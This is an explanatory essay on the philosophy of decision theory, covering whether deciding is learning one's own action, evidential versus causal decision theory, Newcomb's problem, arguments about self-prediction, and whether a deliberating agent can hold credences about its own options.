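# Deciding as finding out what one will do: first-person and third-person accounts of decision

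## What does it mean to say that deciding is learning what one will do?

Decision theory studies how agents, meaning people or anything else that chooses, decide what to do and how they ought to decide. Part of it concerns what sort of event a decision is, and how it looks to the agent making it compared with someone watching. The short essay *Learning can be deciding* gives the example of a woman in a stuffy room who wonders what the temperature will be in ten minutes. That depends partly on the weather and the radiator, but mostly on whether she opens the window, so she can answer her question by opening it or leaving it shut. The essay contrasts such questions with whether it will rain in Paris at midnight, which one might need pressure readings and a model of the atmosphere to answer. To find out whether one will blink in the next five seconds, one can just decide to blink.

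The woman now knows something about the world that she did not know a minute earlier, and she learned it without using an instrument. One family of views, the learning account, takes this literally and holds that to decide is to come to know, by deliberating, which of one's possible actions is the actual one. The rival intervention account holds that a decision sets the action independently of its usual causes (the heat, her habits, her mood), and that a decision is as good as its causal consequences.

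An option is an action that the agent regards as open to it, such as opening the window or leaving it shut. Mullen (2018) proposes a stricter definition, on which an agent's options are typically decisions that it is certain it can make. On this definition, if the window might be stuck, the option is deciding to open it rather than opening it, because the attempt might fail.

A credence is a degree of belief between 0 and 1. Say the woman has credence 0.3 that she will open the window. This is an act credence, because it concerns one of her own options and she holds it while still choosing. Say she also has credence 0.27 that she will open the window and the room will fall below 20 degrees. Conditioning means revising probabilities on the supposition that something is true, and it works by division: the probability of S given A, written P(S | A), is P(S and A) / P(A), so long as P(A) is not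 zero. Here that is 0.27 / 0.3, or 0.9. Supposing that she opens the window, she is nine-tenths sure of a cooler room. (The act credence sits in the denominator, which will cause trouble, since some philosophers deny that a deliberating agent can have one.)

An agent sometimes chooses a policy, which is a rule that gives an action for every sequence of observations. For example, a policy might be to open the window whenever the thermometer has been above 25 degrees for an hour, and otherwise to leave it shut.

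The same ten minutes can also be described in two ways. A third-person account describes the whole world, including the woman, and treats her opening the window as one more event with causes. A neighbour who knows that she cannot bear a warm room might predict it. A first-person account describes the decision from her standpoint while she deliberates. The philosopher Spohn, in *Foundations of Decision Theory and Free Will*, calls this perspective practical and normative because the agent must act and has to think what to do, whereas an observer only describes and explains. Herrmann (2023), in *Naturalizing Decision Theory*, wants a model in which the agent views herself both as a decision-maker and as a part of nature.

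In *Prediction and Decision*, Hieronymi (2026) would replace the metaphor of standpoints with a distinction between two questions, whether I will do something and whether to do it. Evidence bears on the first question, while considerations in favour of the action bear on the second. She worries that the metaphor suggests a person must lose sight of any prediction about herself in order to decide, which people plainly do not always do. One can keep the two descriptions without implying this.

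### Four claims that travel together

The slogan that deciding is learning covers at least four claims:

- (a) The agent does not know its action until it decides.
- (b) The sense of having open alternatives comes from that ignorance.
- (c) Deciding is nothing more than learning which action one takes.
- (d) An agent should rank its options by conditioning on them, that is, by how good it expects things to be given that it takes each one.

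Claim (a) is about what an agent knows, (b) is an explanation of a feeling, (c) is an account of what deciding is, and (d) is advice. Accepting one does not commit anyone to the others without further argument, but it is easy to slide from one to another. The 2018 essay *Decisions are not about changing the world* does this when it uses (b) and (c) to reach a verdict about what to choose.

Hieronymi argues against (b) with the case of a person whose genetic condition has a 30 per cent chance of becoming a terminal illness, and who can do nothing to change that chance. She does not know what will happen, yet she has nothing to decide. Hieronymi concludes that the openness that matters in deciding is dependence on one's decision. A defender of (b) can fairly answer that the claim was about ignorance of one's own action, and falling ill is not an action. Hieronymi needs the reverse case, in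 which a person is already certain what she will do and still has the decision to make. She thinks these cases exist, for example when someone is certain that she will marry her partner. If Hieronymi is right, they also count against (a).

Hieronymi's argument against (c) does not depend on them. A tennis player may predict that she will lose because her opponent is better, or she may decide to throw the match. Either way she expects to lose, but for different reasons. Hieronymi then imagines a volunteer in whose brain neuroscientists have put a chip that controls her thoughts. They tell her that they will send her for a walk at lunchtime, and she believes them. She has now learned what she will do, but Hieronymi argues that "no amount of knowing amounts to deciding". To walk intentionally, the volunteer must still decide to, based on reasons for taking a walk rather than evidence about the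 chip.

A defender of the learning account can reply that deciding is coming to know *by deliberating*, whereas the volunteer came to know by being told. That seems right, but the account then depends on what "deliberating" means. If it means weighing reasons for an action, it involves more than gathering evidence, because the pleasantness of a walk is not, on its face, evidence that one will take it. One could still call deciding a special way of learning, but it is harder to call it *only* learning.

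So a person can accept (a) and deny (c). On this view, the woman does not know whether she will open the window until she decides, and she learns it as a by-product of deciding. Spohn's position is close to this. He holds that a model of a present decision should contain no probabilities for the actions under consideration. Once the agent has judged one of them best, she can easily predict that she will take it, but the prediction follows from the decision and adds nothing to it. His main reason is economy, since the probabilities are not needed to find the best action. He explicitly denies that the agent has a blind spot about herself, so his view only resembles (a). He also rejects (d).

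### Two rules for ranking options

Evidential decision theory (EDT) is claim (d) made into a rule: choose the option whose expected value, conditional on one's taking it, is highest. Let the states S₁, S₂ and so on be the ways the rest of the world might be, exactly one of which is actual, and let u be the value the agent puts on an outcome. The value of an option A is then

V(A) = Σᵢ P(Sᵢ | A) · u(A and Sᵢ)

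Causal decision theory (CDT) is the rule to choose the option whose causal consequences have the highest expected value. It has several formulations. In that of the philosopher David Lewis, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory* presents it, each state Kᵢ is a full hypothesis about how the things the agent cares about do and do not depend causally on what she does now:

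U(A) = Σᵢ P(Kᵢ) · u(A and Kᵢ)

The weights change with the option in the evidential formula but not in the causal formula. Sjölander (2026), in *A causal modeling perspective on decision theory*, expresses this contrast in statistical notation. An EDT agent maximises E(U | A = a), the average result among those who do a. A CDT agent maximises E(U(a)), the average result if an outside intervention made everybody do a, which one can compute using causal graphs.

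The window example shows how the two rules can differ. People open windows in hot rooms, so a building's records might show that rooms with open windows are warmer than rooms with closed ones. A person who had only those records would expect a warmer room conditional on opening the window, although opening it cools the room. The woman in the chair can also feel how warm the room is, and once she conditions on that, the misleading correlation disappears and both rules favour opening the window. The rules usually agree in this way. Yudkowsky and Soares (2017), in *Functional Decision Theory*, note that EDT and CDT give the same answer whenever everything correlated with the action is also caused by it. They can differ only if the action is correlated with something it does not cause, and the correlation remains after the agent conditions on what she knows about herself.

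### Newcomb's problem

The physicist William Newcomb devised such a case, and Nozick (1969) first published it in *Newcomb's Problem and Two Principles of Choice*. An agent faces a transparent box holding 1,000 dollars and an opaque box holding either a million dollars or nothing. She may take the opaque box alone or take both. A predictor has already forecast her choice. If the predictor forecast that she would take only the opaque box, it put the million in that box; otherwise it left the box empty. The agent knows all this. In the version used here, she also knows that the predictor is right 99 per cent of the time, both about people who take one box and about people who take two.

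| | Predictor expected one box | Predictor expected two boxes |
|---|---|---|
| Take the opaque box only | 1,000,000 | 0 |
| Take both boxes | 1,001,000 | 1,000 |

With dollars standing in for value, the EDT sums are

One box: 0.99 × 1,000,000 + 0.01 × 0 = 990,000

Two boxes: 0.01 × 1,001,000 + 0.99 × 1,000 = 11,000

and one box wins easily. The statistician Neal (2026), in *When to Take One Box, When to Take Two*, points out that the predictor need not be anywhere near this good: EDT favours one box at any accuracy above 0.5005.

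For CDT, nothing the agent does now can alter a forecast already made, so the only relevant hypotheses are that the opaque box is full and that it is empty. Let p be her credence that it is full. Then

One box: 1,000,000 × p + 0 × (1 − p) = 1,000,000p

Two boxes: 1,001,000 × p + 1,000 × (1 − p) = 1,000,000p + 1,000

Two boxes come out ahead by 1,000 dollars, whatever p is.

People who take one box in Newcomb's problem say that nearly everyone who did so before them left with a million, and that the only aim was to get money. The textbook *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* gives an argument for taking both boxes, in which a friend has seen inside the opaque box and can signal which choice would be better for the agent. The friend will signal "both" whether the box is empty or full. The agent therefore knows the advice without receiving it, and it is hard to see why the agent should ignore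 it. As for the one-boxers' wealth, people who fly business class are also richer than people who fly economy, but buying the more expensive ticket did not make them richer. Neal remarks that fifty-seven years of debate have produced no consensus.

The 99 per cent figure belongs to a third-person account, since it is a frequency that an outside observer could collect. The EDT calculation uses the agent's own credences, conditional on each option and on everything she knows about herself. Neal holds that a Newcomb problem is genuine only if these credences agree with the observer's figure. They can easily differ. In one story he discusses, the predictor has asked a contestant only whether she is a graduate student in philosophy. She is, and she knows that such students overwhelmingly take both boxes, so she can work out before choosing that the opaque box is almost certainly empty. If her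 credence that it is full is 0.01 whichever option she supposes, EDT gives 10,000 for one box and 11,000 for two, and no longer conflicts with CDT.

The philosopher Ellery Eells generalised the point, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. If an agent's beliefs and desires cause both her choice and the forecast, and she knows what they are, then she learns nothing further about the forecast from her choice, and EDT also implies that she should take both boxes. Critics answer that many agents do not know their own beliefs and desires that well, so the two calculations still give different results for these agents.

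The CDT sum also shows how someone can hold (a) and deny (d). Let q be the agent's act credence that she will take one box. Her credence that the opaque box is full is then p = 0.99q + 0.01(1 − q) = 0.01 + 0.98q. If she has no idea what she will do and q is 0.5, then p is also 0.5, and the causal sums are 500,000 for taking one box and 501,000 for taking both. She is as ignorant of her own action as (a) could require, but she can still rank her options without conditioning on them.

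At q = 1 the causal sum for one box is 990,000, and at q = 0 the causal sum for two boxes is 11,000. These equal the EDT figures. An agent who follows EDT values each option using the credence about the box that she would have if she learned she was taking that option, while an agent who follows CDT uses her current credence for both.

If deciding is learning what one will do, it seems natural to judge an option by what one would expect on learning that one takes it. This gives the sum with 990,000 against 11,000. If a decision instead sets the action independently of its usual causes, supposing a different action changes neither the past forecast nor p, so the causal sum looks like the right one.

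Neither step is forced. Claim (c) is about the end of deliberation, when the agent knows what she does. While she is still ranking her options, she has not learned which she takes. She can only suppose that she takes both boxes, either by asking what this would indicate about the box or by asking what would follow if she did it. Claim (c) does not determine which kind of supposing should guide her. An evidential theorist also does not need (c). The philosopher Richard Jeffrey, who set out the evidential theory in 1965, left causal relations out of his principles for the sake of parsimony, and somebody who follows him can still believe that opening a window cools the room.

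## Can an agent know what it will do before it has decided?

The woman in the stuffy room does not know whether she will open the window until she decides. Around 1960 several philosophers argued that no agent can know what she will do before deciding, because someone who already knew would have nothing left to decide. Rabinowicz, in *Does Practical Deliberation Crowd Out SELF-Prediction?*, separates this claim about knowledge and certainty from the further claim that a deliberating agent cannot even have act credences, which are degrees of belief about what she will do.

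### The argument from foreknowledge

Stuart Hampshire and H. L. A. Hart made the case in 1958, Carl Ginet in 1962 and Richard Taylor in 1964. The core that they share runs roughly as follows:

1. To deliberate about whether to do something is to try to settle whether one will do it.
2. Nobody can try to settle a question that she regards as settled already.
3. Someone who knows that she will do something regards it as settled that she will.
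4. So nobody can deliberate about whether to do something while knowing that she will do it.

Hampshire and Hart accepted that people can know their own future actions, either by predicting them or by deciding on them. A person is uncertain while she is making up her mind, and the uncertainty ends when she decides. The physicist Erwin Schrödinger similarly wrote, in a passage reproduced in Information Philosopher's *Indeterminism and Free Will*, that the actor knows what is going to happen with the greatest certainty there is, but only at the very last moment, and before that is often in doubt or completely ignorant.

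Taylor went on to argue that determinism, the view that the past and the laws of nature together fix everything that happens, is false. Lee (2004), in *Taylor's Deliberation Argument (IP3 377bf)*, gives his argument three premises. The first is that people can deliberate about whether they will do something. The second is that they cannot deliberate about it if it is possible to know beforehand what they will do. The third is that if determinism is true, it is possible to know this beforehand. Ginet argued in much the same way that decisions have no causes, since a person who learned the causes of her decision could know it in advance.

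Taylor's argument depends on whether it is *possible* to know what one will do, but steps 1 to 4 only rule out deliberating while one *actually* knows. The woman could perhaps find out by asking the neighbour, who is good at predicting her, but she can still deliberate because she has not asked. Determinism also does not imply that she could learn the relevant facts about the past, do the calculation in ten minutes, or receive the answer without changing in a way that invalidates it.

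Step 4 matters even without the conclusion about determinism. In *Two Problems with Knowing the Future*, Hunt (1997) discusses the worry that if one already believes that some part of the future will turn out a certain way, that part is no longer within one's agency. If so, an omniscient being could not decide anything.

### Forecasts that change their subject

MacKay, in *Need Human Choice Imply Physical Indeterminateness?*, imagines someone about to choose between porridge and prunes for breakfast. MacKay, who studied the brain, was willing to suppose that it is a fully determinate mechanism. An observer who knew everything about this person's brain and surroundings, and had unlimited powers of calculation, could then forecast her choice correctly, as long as he kept the forecast from her. If he showed it to her, reading it would change her brain, which would no longer be in the state he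 calculated from. He could try to allow for the change, but reading the new forecast would change her brain too, and so on without end.

MacKay (1960) goes further in *Man as a Mechanism*, a talk that draws on his paper in *Mind* of the same year. If an agent believed a forecast of her own decision, she would put it out of date, so she would be wrong to believe it. He holds that a claim is true only if anyone would be right to believe it. The forecast is therefore valid for the silent observer without being *true*, and for the agent the choice is "logically indeterminate". She would be right to believe that she has a decision to make and that nobody will make it if she does not.

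Ten years later, MacKay (1970) put the point in terms of assent in *Scientific Beliefs about Oneself*. He argued that anyone who accepts the theory and data of celestial mechanics is logically committed to accepting the dates it predicts for future eclipses. She is not committed in the same way to accepting a forecast of what she will eat for breakfast.

MacKay did not think this of every forecast about oneself. If a scientist tells someone how fast she is breathing, the news may alter her breathing, but he can work out the effect in advance and give her a figure that will be correct once she has read it. Suppose, with invented numbers, that when she is told she will take r breaths a minute, she takes 12 + r/4. If he announces 12, she takes 15. If he announces 15, she takes 15.75, and if he announces 15.75, she takes about 15.94. He could go on correcting the figure forever, but the corrected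 figures approach a limit of 16, and if he announces 16, she takes 12 + 4 = 16.

Fink, in *Indeterminacy of a Free Choice*, thinks that the same may hold for choices, because a forecast can already include the effect of announcing it. Whether such a forecast exists at breakfast depends on how the chooser reacts. With two options there are four possibilities:

| Chooser | Told "porridge" | Told "prunes" | Announced forecasts that come true |
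|---|---|---|---|
| Always eats porridge | porridge | porridge | "porridge" |
| Always eats prunes | prunes | prunes | "prunes" |
| Goes along with the forecast | porridge | prunes | either |
| Defies the forecast | prunes | porridge | none |

Only the defiant chooser makes every announced forecast false. The compliant one also gives MacKay some support, since either forecast would come true if the observer announced it, and it is hard to see how the science could oblige her to accept one rather than the other. The devoted porridge-eater is a problem for him, because she would be right to believe "porridge". Reading the word changes her brain, but the change does not affect what she eats. MacKay's strict argument applies to a complete description of the part of the brain that takes in the description, and a forecast of one choice contains far less than that.

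Major C. W. Hume, a member of MacKay's audience, raised a difficulty. The scientist might calculate that telling a man "porridge" will make him choose prunes out of contrariness, and so privately predict prunes while telling him "porridge". MacKay answered that the private prediction would also become invalid if the scientist told it to the man. That is correct for a man this contrary, but the scientist has still predicted his choice, taking the effect of the announcement into account.

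Fink thinks we need not accept that a forecast can be valid for one person and not for another. He recommends the reply of J. W. N. Watkins, who restated the forecasts with an "other things being equal" clause. The observer's claim becomes something like "If nobody tells her the forecast, she will choose porridge." Everyone can accept that, including her, and it stays true after she reads it. But she can no longer infer from it what she will do, because she has now been told the forecast. This preserves the difference between her position and the observer's without a special kind of truth for each, and it seems the better description.

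### The rebel and the prediction machine

The defiant chooser is enough for an exact argument, called a diagonal argument after a proof technique that reverses each entry on the diagonal of a table. Askell's *Does deliberation limit prediction?* (2019) uses the example of a man called Bob and a machine that predicts his actions with 99 per cent accuracy when he has not seen its forecast. Bob does not do something if he hears that the probability of his doing it is 50 per cent or more, and he does it if he hears a lower figure. Researchers ask the machine what Bob will do after they show him its answer.

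Askell reduces the story to three assumptions:

- Prediction: some process f always forecasts correctly what any process will do.
- Rebellion: some process g, given a forecast of its own behaviour, always does something else.
- Co-implementation: g can run with f's forecast as its input.

Suppose all three assumptions hold. If f forecasts that g will act, g receives the forecast and does not act. If f forecasts that g will not act, g acts. Either way f is wrong, so at least one of the assumptions must be false.

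Giving up Co-implementation would mean the machine breaks down or prints nonsense whenever the researchers try the experiment, and there is no independent reason to expect that. Giving up Rebellion would mean Bob cannot defy a forecast he has read. Askell finds this implausible when the forecast comes from someone else, but less implausible when Bob is his own forecaster. If Bob cannot help forming an accurate prediction between intending to act and acting, he will never get to rebel against it.

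The remaining option is to reject Prediction, which leads to the thesis Askell calls "deliberation limits prediction". If an agent is free to choose between its options, it will not always be possible to predict what it does, even with full information about the agent and its situation, and even if the agent uses no randomness. This thesis is weaker than the view that deliberation excludes act credences, since it allows that agents often predict themselves accurately, but it is stronger in that it also limits what other people can predict.

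Nobody can correctly predict what Bob will do and also tell him the prediction, but others can still predict him if they keep the prediction from him. A second machine, whose output Bob never sees, can predict him correctly every time by working out what the first machine will announce and reporting the opposite. If Bob gets access to the second machine, he can defy that one as well, but a third machine could then predict him.

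The thesis does not seem to depend much on freedom either. A lamp wired to go on whenever a screen reads "off", and to go off whenever it reads "on", would falsify every forecast on that screen without deliberating. MacKay himself accepted that one could set up the logic of his argument in a computer program, although he denied that computers believe anything. Askell suggests that the failures may not be very troubling, because they occur where the prediction affects the outcome it is about. That seems right, and it means that the thesis is mostly about responding to forecasts, which both deliberating agents and lamps can do. The same pattern recurs with agents that prove theorems about their own actions.

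### No shortcut to one's own verdict

Unlike Bob, most people are not given forecasts, but they still do not know what they will decide. In *A Turing test for free will*, the physicist Lloyd (2013) looks for an explanation in the theory of computation. He treats a decider as a Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a computer. The machine takes a yes-or-no problem and answers yes, answers no, or runs for ever. Alan Turing proved that no program can tell, for every program and every input, whether the program will eventually stop. So no general method can tell whether a decider will reach a decision, let alone which one.

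People do not have for ever, so Lloyd adds a time limit T, measured in computational steps, and counts silence as a no. With a limit, as *Free agency and determinism* (2021) notes in its account of his argument, a program that predicts every decision does exist. It can simply run the decider until time is up. What remains is whether any method could be quicker than that. Lloyd adapts a proof by Juris Hartmanis and Richard Stearns to show that no general method can always be:

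1. Number the deciders and the problems. Let f(d, k) be the answer that decider d gives to problem k within time T.
2. Suppose that some method computes f(d, k) within time T for every d and k.
3. Define a new decider g. Given problem k, it returns the opposite of f(k, k), which is the opposite of what decider number k answers to problem number k.
4. Reversing an answer takes almost no extra work, so g also finishes within time T. It is therefore one of the deciders on the list and has a number, which one can also call g.
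5. Give decider g the problem with its own number. By definition its answer is the opposite of f(g, g). But f(g, g) is, also by definition, the answer that g gives. This is a contradiction.

So any general method for finding out what deciders decide must sometimes take longer than the deciders themselves. Lloyd applies the same reasoning to a decider answering questions about herself, and concludes that simulating oneself is less efficient than being oneself.

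The proof shows that every method of prediction is too slow for some decider facing some problem. It does not show that any particular person's choice of lunch lacks a shortcut. Lloyd therefore overstates the result when he writes that *anyone* who wants to know a decision must put in at least as much effort as the decider did. His own appendix contains a counterexample. For years he and his wife had lunch at the same restaurant in Santa Fe. He would study the menu for a long time, feeling that anything was possible, and then order the half plate of chile rellenos with posole instead of rice. His wife knew all along what he would order, presumably from remembering his earlier orders rather than simulating his brain.

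The bound also applies to the number of steps a prediction takes, not to the time. Even where there is no shortcut, an outsider with faster equipment can run through the same steps and finish before the agent does. Lloyd imagines a computer that simulates a person's brain faster than real time and shows her the decision she is still struggling to reach. She can't get ahead of her decision in this way herself, because she has only her own brain to run the steps on and it is already busy making the decision.

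MacKay credits the basic logical point to the philosopher Karl Popper. According to Takacs, Popper held that the impossibility of self-prediction makes the universe as a whole indeterministic, whereas most authors conclude only that determinism does not guarantee complete predictability. The examples support the weaker conclusion, because Bob may be fully deterministic and the second machine can still predict him.

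### Knowing and still deliberating

Lloyd might have noticed his own record with the chile rellenos. Someone who orders the same coffee every morning may know as she joins the queue what she will order, and still look over the menu. Is she deliberating? A defender of the foreknowledge argument can answer that she strongly expects to order the coffee but isn't certain, or that she made up her mind long ago and reads the menu out of habit. Either answer is plausible in this case.

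Hieronymi describes someone who has not yet decided whether to adopt a child. Her best friend is confident that she will, and because she trusts her friend's judgement, she becomes confident of it too. But the decision is momentous, and she has not made it because she does not yet see the reasons in the way her friend expects her to. Hieronymi uses testimony to block the reply that the certainty is just the result of having decided, since here it came from the friend. The person does not need to put the prediction out of her mind as she works through her reasons, and if she finds them persuasive, that only confirms how well her friend knows her.

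If this case is possible, step 2 of the foreknowledge argument is false. She can settle a question by weighing reasons even though somebody has already told her the answer, much as a student can look up a result at the back of the book and then work through the proof. Being certain does not excuse her from deliberating, since she is certain that she will adopt *as a result of* deciding to.

One might object that she cannot take seriously the reasons against adopting while she is sure that she will adopt. Hieronymi replies that deciding whether to do something means answering a question whose answer could be no, but that one need not dwell on a future in which one answers no. This fits a parent who decides to reassure a child, but it fits less well with somebody torn between two jobs, who does seem to have to imagine taking each.

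Fink makes a smaller concession to such cases. Knowing something is different from having it in mind, so a person who knows how she will decide could think about something else for a while and later go back to deliberating. He admits that this stream of consciousness may seem "a little schizophrenic". On Hieronymi's view, the person need not put what she knows out of her mind in order to deliberate.

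### What a deliberator has to believe

Kapitan reports that Taylor thought a person who deliberates must assume that the choice is "up to himself". According to *Closing the door on the belief in ability thesis*, Taylor and Ginet take this to mean believing in a freedom that determinism would rule out, while Daniel Dennett and Kapitan require only that the options be open as far as the agent knows.

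Suppose the woman in the stuffy room is a convinced determinist. She believes that the past and the laws of nature already rule out one of her options, opening the window or leaving it shut, but she doesn't know which. If Dennett and Kapitan are right, she can still deliberate, because each option is compatible with what she believes about the world so far. Her presumption that both are open can be false without preventing her from deliberating. This seems right, since determinists do make everyday choices.

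But not knowing is not enough, as Hieronymi's case of the genetic condition shows. The philosopher Derk Pereboom therefore requires the agent both to be uncertain which option she will take and to believe that her deliberation will normally lead her to do what she judges best. A determinist can hold this belief too. Hieronymi would drop the uncertainty requirement but keep a condition like the second, that the outcome depends on one's decision. So they disagree only about people who have become certain what they will decide in some way other than by deciding, such as by trusting a friend.

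Such people are probably rare. Other people don't know what they will do while they are deliberating, but this is a fact about them and what they have worked out so far. When Lloyd looked at the menu, he did not know what he would order. His wife did, and a few minutes later he did too. Fink argues that a decision is no less free when an observer gets better at predicting it, and that the uncertainty that matters is the decider's own during deliberation. The lunch is consistent with this, since Lloyd chose the chile rellenos and would have done so even if his wife could not have predicted it.

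## Can a deliberating agent give probabilities to its own options?

The argument from foreknowledge does not rule out that Lloyd could have been 90 per cent confident, before he decided, that he would order the chile rellenos. Spohn, writing in 1977, and the philosopher Isaac Levi go further. Levi's slogan is that deliberation crowds out prediction, and both hold that an agent choosing among options should have no act credences for them at all.

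### What gets crowded out

Rabinowicz distinguishes a weak thesis, that an agent does not give her options credences of 0 or 1 while choosing among them, from the strong thesis that she gives them no credences at all. Levi (2007), in *Deliberation Does Crowd Out Prediction*, accepts the strong thesis but objects to the wording of the weak one, because a credence of 0 doesn't always rule something out. If someone tosses a fair coin forever, the probability that the share of heads fails to settle at one half is 0, but that could still happen. Levi instead requires only that each option be a serious possibility, meaning compatible with everything the agent is certain of.

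The strong thesis could mean that act credences do not exist during deliberation, that they exist but are irrational, or only that they are useless. Hájek (2016), in *Deliberation Welcomes Prediction*, attacks the claim that they are irrational, which he renames the DARC thesis ("Deliberation Annihilates Reflexive Credences"). By 2007 Levi is closer to the claim that they are useless. He allows that an agent could coherently have act credences while deliberating, but he calls them "a useless epiphenomenon" and holds that she should not use them to evaluate her options.

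The claim about existence is the hardest to believe. An agent may have estimated yesterday, on good evidence, how likely she was to take an option today. She still has that evidence and remembers it, so a defender of the claim must explain why she no longer has the estimate. Rabinowicz suggests that a defender could divide the mind into a part that predicts, which keeps the estimate, and a part that chooses, which has no access to it. The philosopher Howard Sobel remarked to him that a deliberator who is interrupted and asked what she expects to do finds that she already has an opinion. Nobody would say that the question had created it "except for the sake of maintaining an argument".

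The strong thesis concerns only unconditional credences. The woman in the stuffy room can still be 90% confident that the room will get cooler, supposing that she opens the window. But the thesis also applies to unconditional credences about anything that the agent takes to be correlated with her options. In the Newcomb problem described earlier, her credence p that the opaque box is full was 0.01 + 0.98q, where q was her credence that she would take one box. If p is 0.745, then q has to be 0.75. So an agent who cannot have q cannot have p either, and Spohn and Levi accept this consequence. In Hájek's example, he is choosing between a holiday in Italy and one in Iraq, and he believes that his wife will worry if and only if he goes to Iraq. If the thesis is true, he cannot have a credence that his wife will worry.

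### What would she pay for a bet on herself?

The best-known argument for the strong thesis starts from the way decision theorists measure belief. Frank Ramsey proposed in 1926 that a person's degree of belief in a claim, or credence, is roughly the extent to which she is prepared to act on it, and that we can measure it by offering her bets. Suppose a bet costs C and pays a prize S if the claim is true. The bet is fair for her if she would as willingly buy it as sell it, and C/S is then her betting rate for the claim. If she finds 90 a fair price for a prize of 200, her betting rate is 0.45, and Ramsey would say that this is her credence. The method works only if the ratio stays the same for different prizes.

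Suppose an agent is choosing between option A, worth 10 to her, and option B, worth 8. Someone offers her a bet that costs C and pays S if she does B. If she buys it and does B, she gets 8 + S − C. If she ignores it and does A, she gets 10. So the bet is worth buying only if S − C is more than 2. The table compares her prices with those of someone betting on rain with credence 0.7 that it will rain.

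| Prize | Highest price for the bet on B | Price ÷ prize | Highest price for the bet on rain | Price ÷ prize |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.70 | 0.7 |
| 3 | just under 1 | 1/3 | 2.10 | 0.7 |
| 5 | just under 3 | 3/5 | 3.50 | 0.7 |

With a prize of 100 she would pay almost 98. The ratio of price to prize depends on how far the prize exceeds the gap of 2 between her options, so no single betting rate can be read as her credence in B. She would also sell the bet on B at any price above 0, since she can keep the money and do A. For a prize of 5 she would therefore take either side of the bet at any price between 0 and 3, but a fair price is supposed to be unique.

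This is essentially Spohn's argument as Rabinowicz reconstructs it. Rabinowicz replies first that buying a bet on B is not the same as deciding to do B. The prices in the table are correct only if an agent who buys the bet is certain that she will then do B. Suppose she can buy the prize of 5 for 2.90, but is only 80 per cent sure that she would then do B. Buying is worth 0.8 × 10.10 + 0.2 × 7.10 = 9.50, which is less than the 10 she gets by ignoring the bet. She could be certain of doing B after buying the bet if she were certain of her own rationality. But if she can also work out which option is rational, she must give her other options a credence of 0, which contradicts the weak thesis.

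Rabinowicz then repairs the argument himself. Suppose she thinks it only probable that she would do B after buying the bet. The offer moves her from thinking B unlikely to thinking it likely, so it changes the credence it was meant to measure, much as a hot thermometer changes the temperature of a drop of water.

The repaired argument threatens to rule out probabilities for an agent's future actions too, because a bet offered today on what she will do next month can also give her a new motive. Rabinowicz considers a bettor who forgets each bet as soon as she makes it, so that it gives her no new motive when she acts next month. But if she chooses the action and the bet together, she has no time to forget. He therefore concedes that a deliberating agent has no betting rates for her present options, and concludes that she can have credences about them without betting rates.

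The philosopher James M. Joyce gave a similar answer in 2002, which Liu and Price (2019) discuss in *Ramsey and Joyce on Deliberation and Prediction*. Joyce thinks the argument shows that act credences are difficult to measure, not that they are incoherent. Rabinowicz points out that betting on rain also requires some idealisation, because a bookmaker who offers the bet might know something about the weather.

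Rabinowicz designs a bet that would measure an act credence. The agent commits herself to a price without knowing whether she will have to buy or sell the bet, and she has no idea how likely each is. Say her credence in B is 0.25 and the bet pays 4 if she does B. At a price of 1, buying and selling both have an expected gain of 0. At a price of 2, buying has an expected gain of −1, and at a price of 0.50, selling has an expected gain of −0.50. If she judges such commitments by their worst expected gain, as the philosophers Peter Gärdenfors and Nils-Eric Sahlin recommend, she will accept only a price of 1, and dividing that price by the prize of 4 gives her credence, 1/4. Levi's own rule for such choices would make her refuse even that price. Rabinowicz admits that such total uncertainty is rare. As soon as the agent suspects that she is more likely to be the buyer, she has a new reason to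 do B.

### Would the rules of choice have anything left to forbid?

Levi has a different argument, which uses a bet on the better option. Let the agent still value A at 10 and B at 8, and let the bet pay 3 if she does A. Even at a price of 3 she can buy it, do A and end up with 10, whereas B gives her at most 8. She therefore loses nothing by paying the whole prize. Levi reasons as follows:

1. The agent would pay the whole prize for a bet on A, so her betting rate for A is 1.
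2. If her credence is her betting rate, she is certain that she will do A.
3. By the weak thesis, something that she is certain not to do is not an option for her. So A is her only option.
4. The same holds whenever she assigns credences to her options, so the rules of rational choice never exclude anything that she has the option of doing.

Levi wants the rules of choice to exclude some options that the agent could take, so he rejects the assumption that she has credences for her options. Rejecting the weak thesis would also block the argument. Anyone who agrees with Hieronymi that a person can be certain what she will do while still deciding would not accept step 3.

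Rabinowicz objects to step 1. The agent would pay the whole prize for the bet *together with* doing A, but it does not follow that she would pay as much for the bet alone. A motorist stuck behind a slow vehicle may be glad to swerve into the next lane and accelerate, but he had better not accelerate if he doubts that he will swerve. Levi answers that buying the bet and doing A is one of the agent's options, and that having an option means being sure of carrying it out if one chooses it. He thinks that a bet considered alone belongs to a situation in which the agent is only predicting what she will do.

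Levi seems right that someone who controls both the bet and the action can choose them as a package. But the price she would pay then reflects what she prefers and what she controls, so it is no longer clear why it should count as a measure of belief. Levi partly agrees. He says he always meant the argument to assume that credences are betting rates, although he had not said so in print, and that a betting rate for a present option does not reveal a degree of belief. Rabinowicz had already given up betting rates for present options, so the two disagree less than the titles of their papers suggest.

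Hájek objects to the claim that a rational agent must be certain that she will choose rationally. Whether she is rational is a matter of fact about which she has incomplete evidence, and even if she is rational now, she might not be when she chooses. Even if she is certain that she will choose rationally, she may need time to work out which option is the rational one, and until then the others remain serious possibilities. Levi could reply that an ideally rational agent sees the answer at once. But such an agent does not deliberate, so Hájek suggests that the thesis would then be that *rationality* crowds out deliberation.

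Hájek also considers a tie, in which a diner tosses a fair coin to choose between equally good red and white wines. She should then have credence 1/2 in choosing each. This is a weaker counterexample, because it is doubtful that she is still deliberating once she has decided to follow the coin.

### Do act credences have any use?

Spohn's argument from economy, that nobody needs act credences to find the best option, does not depend on bets. Rabinowicz thinks that this is not enough to justify an agent in dropping a credence she already has, since starting to deliberate gives her no new evidence against it. The credence might also help her deliberate efficiently, because she can reasonably spend less time on an option that looks unattractive and that she thinks she is very unlikely to choose. Act credences also seem to explain why some people keep changing their minds, for example when an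 inclination towards an option is evidence that the option is bad. Spohn replied that these uses belong to a theory of the process of deliberating, and that decision theory was never meant to be such a theory.

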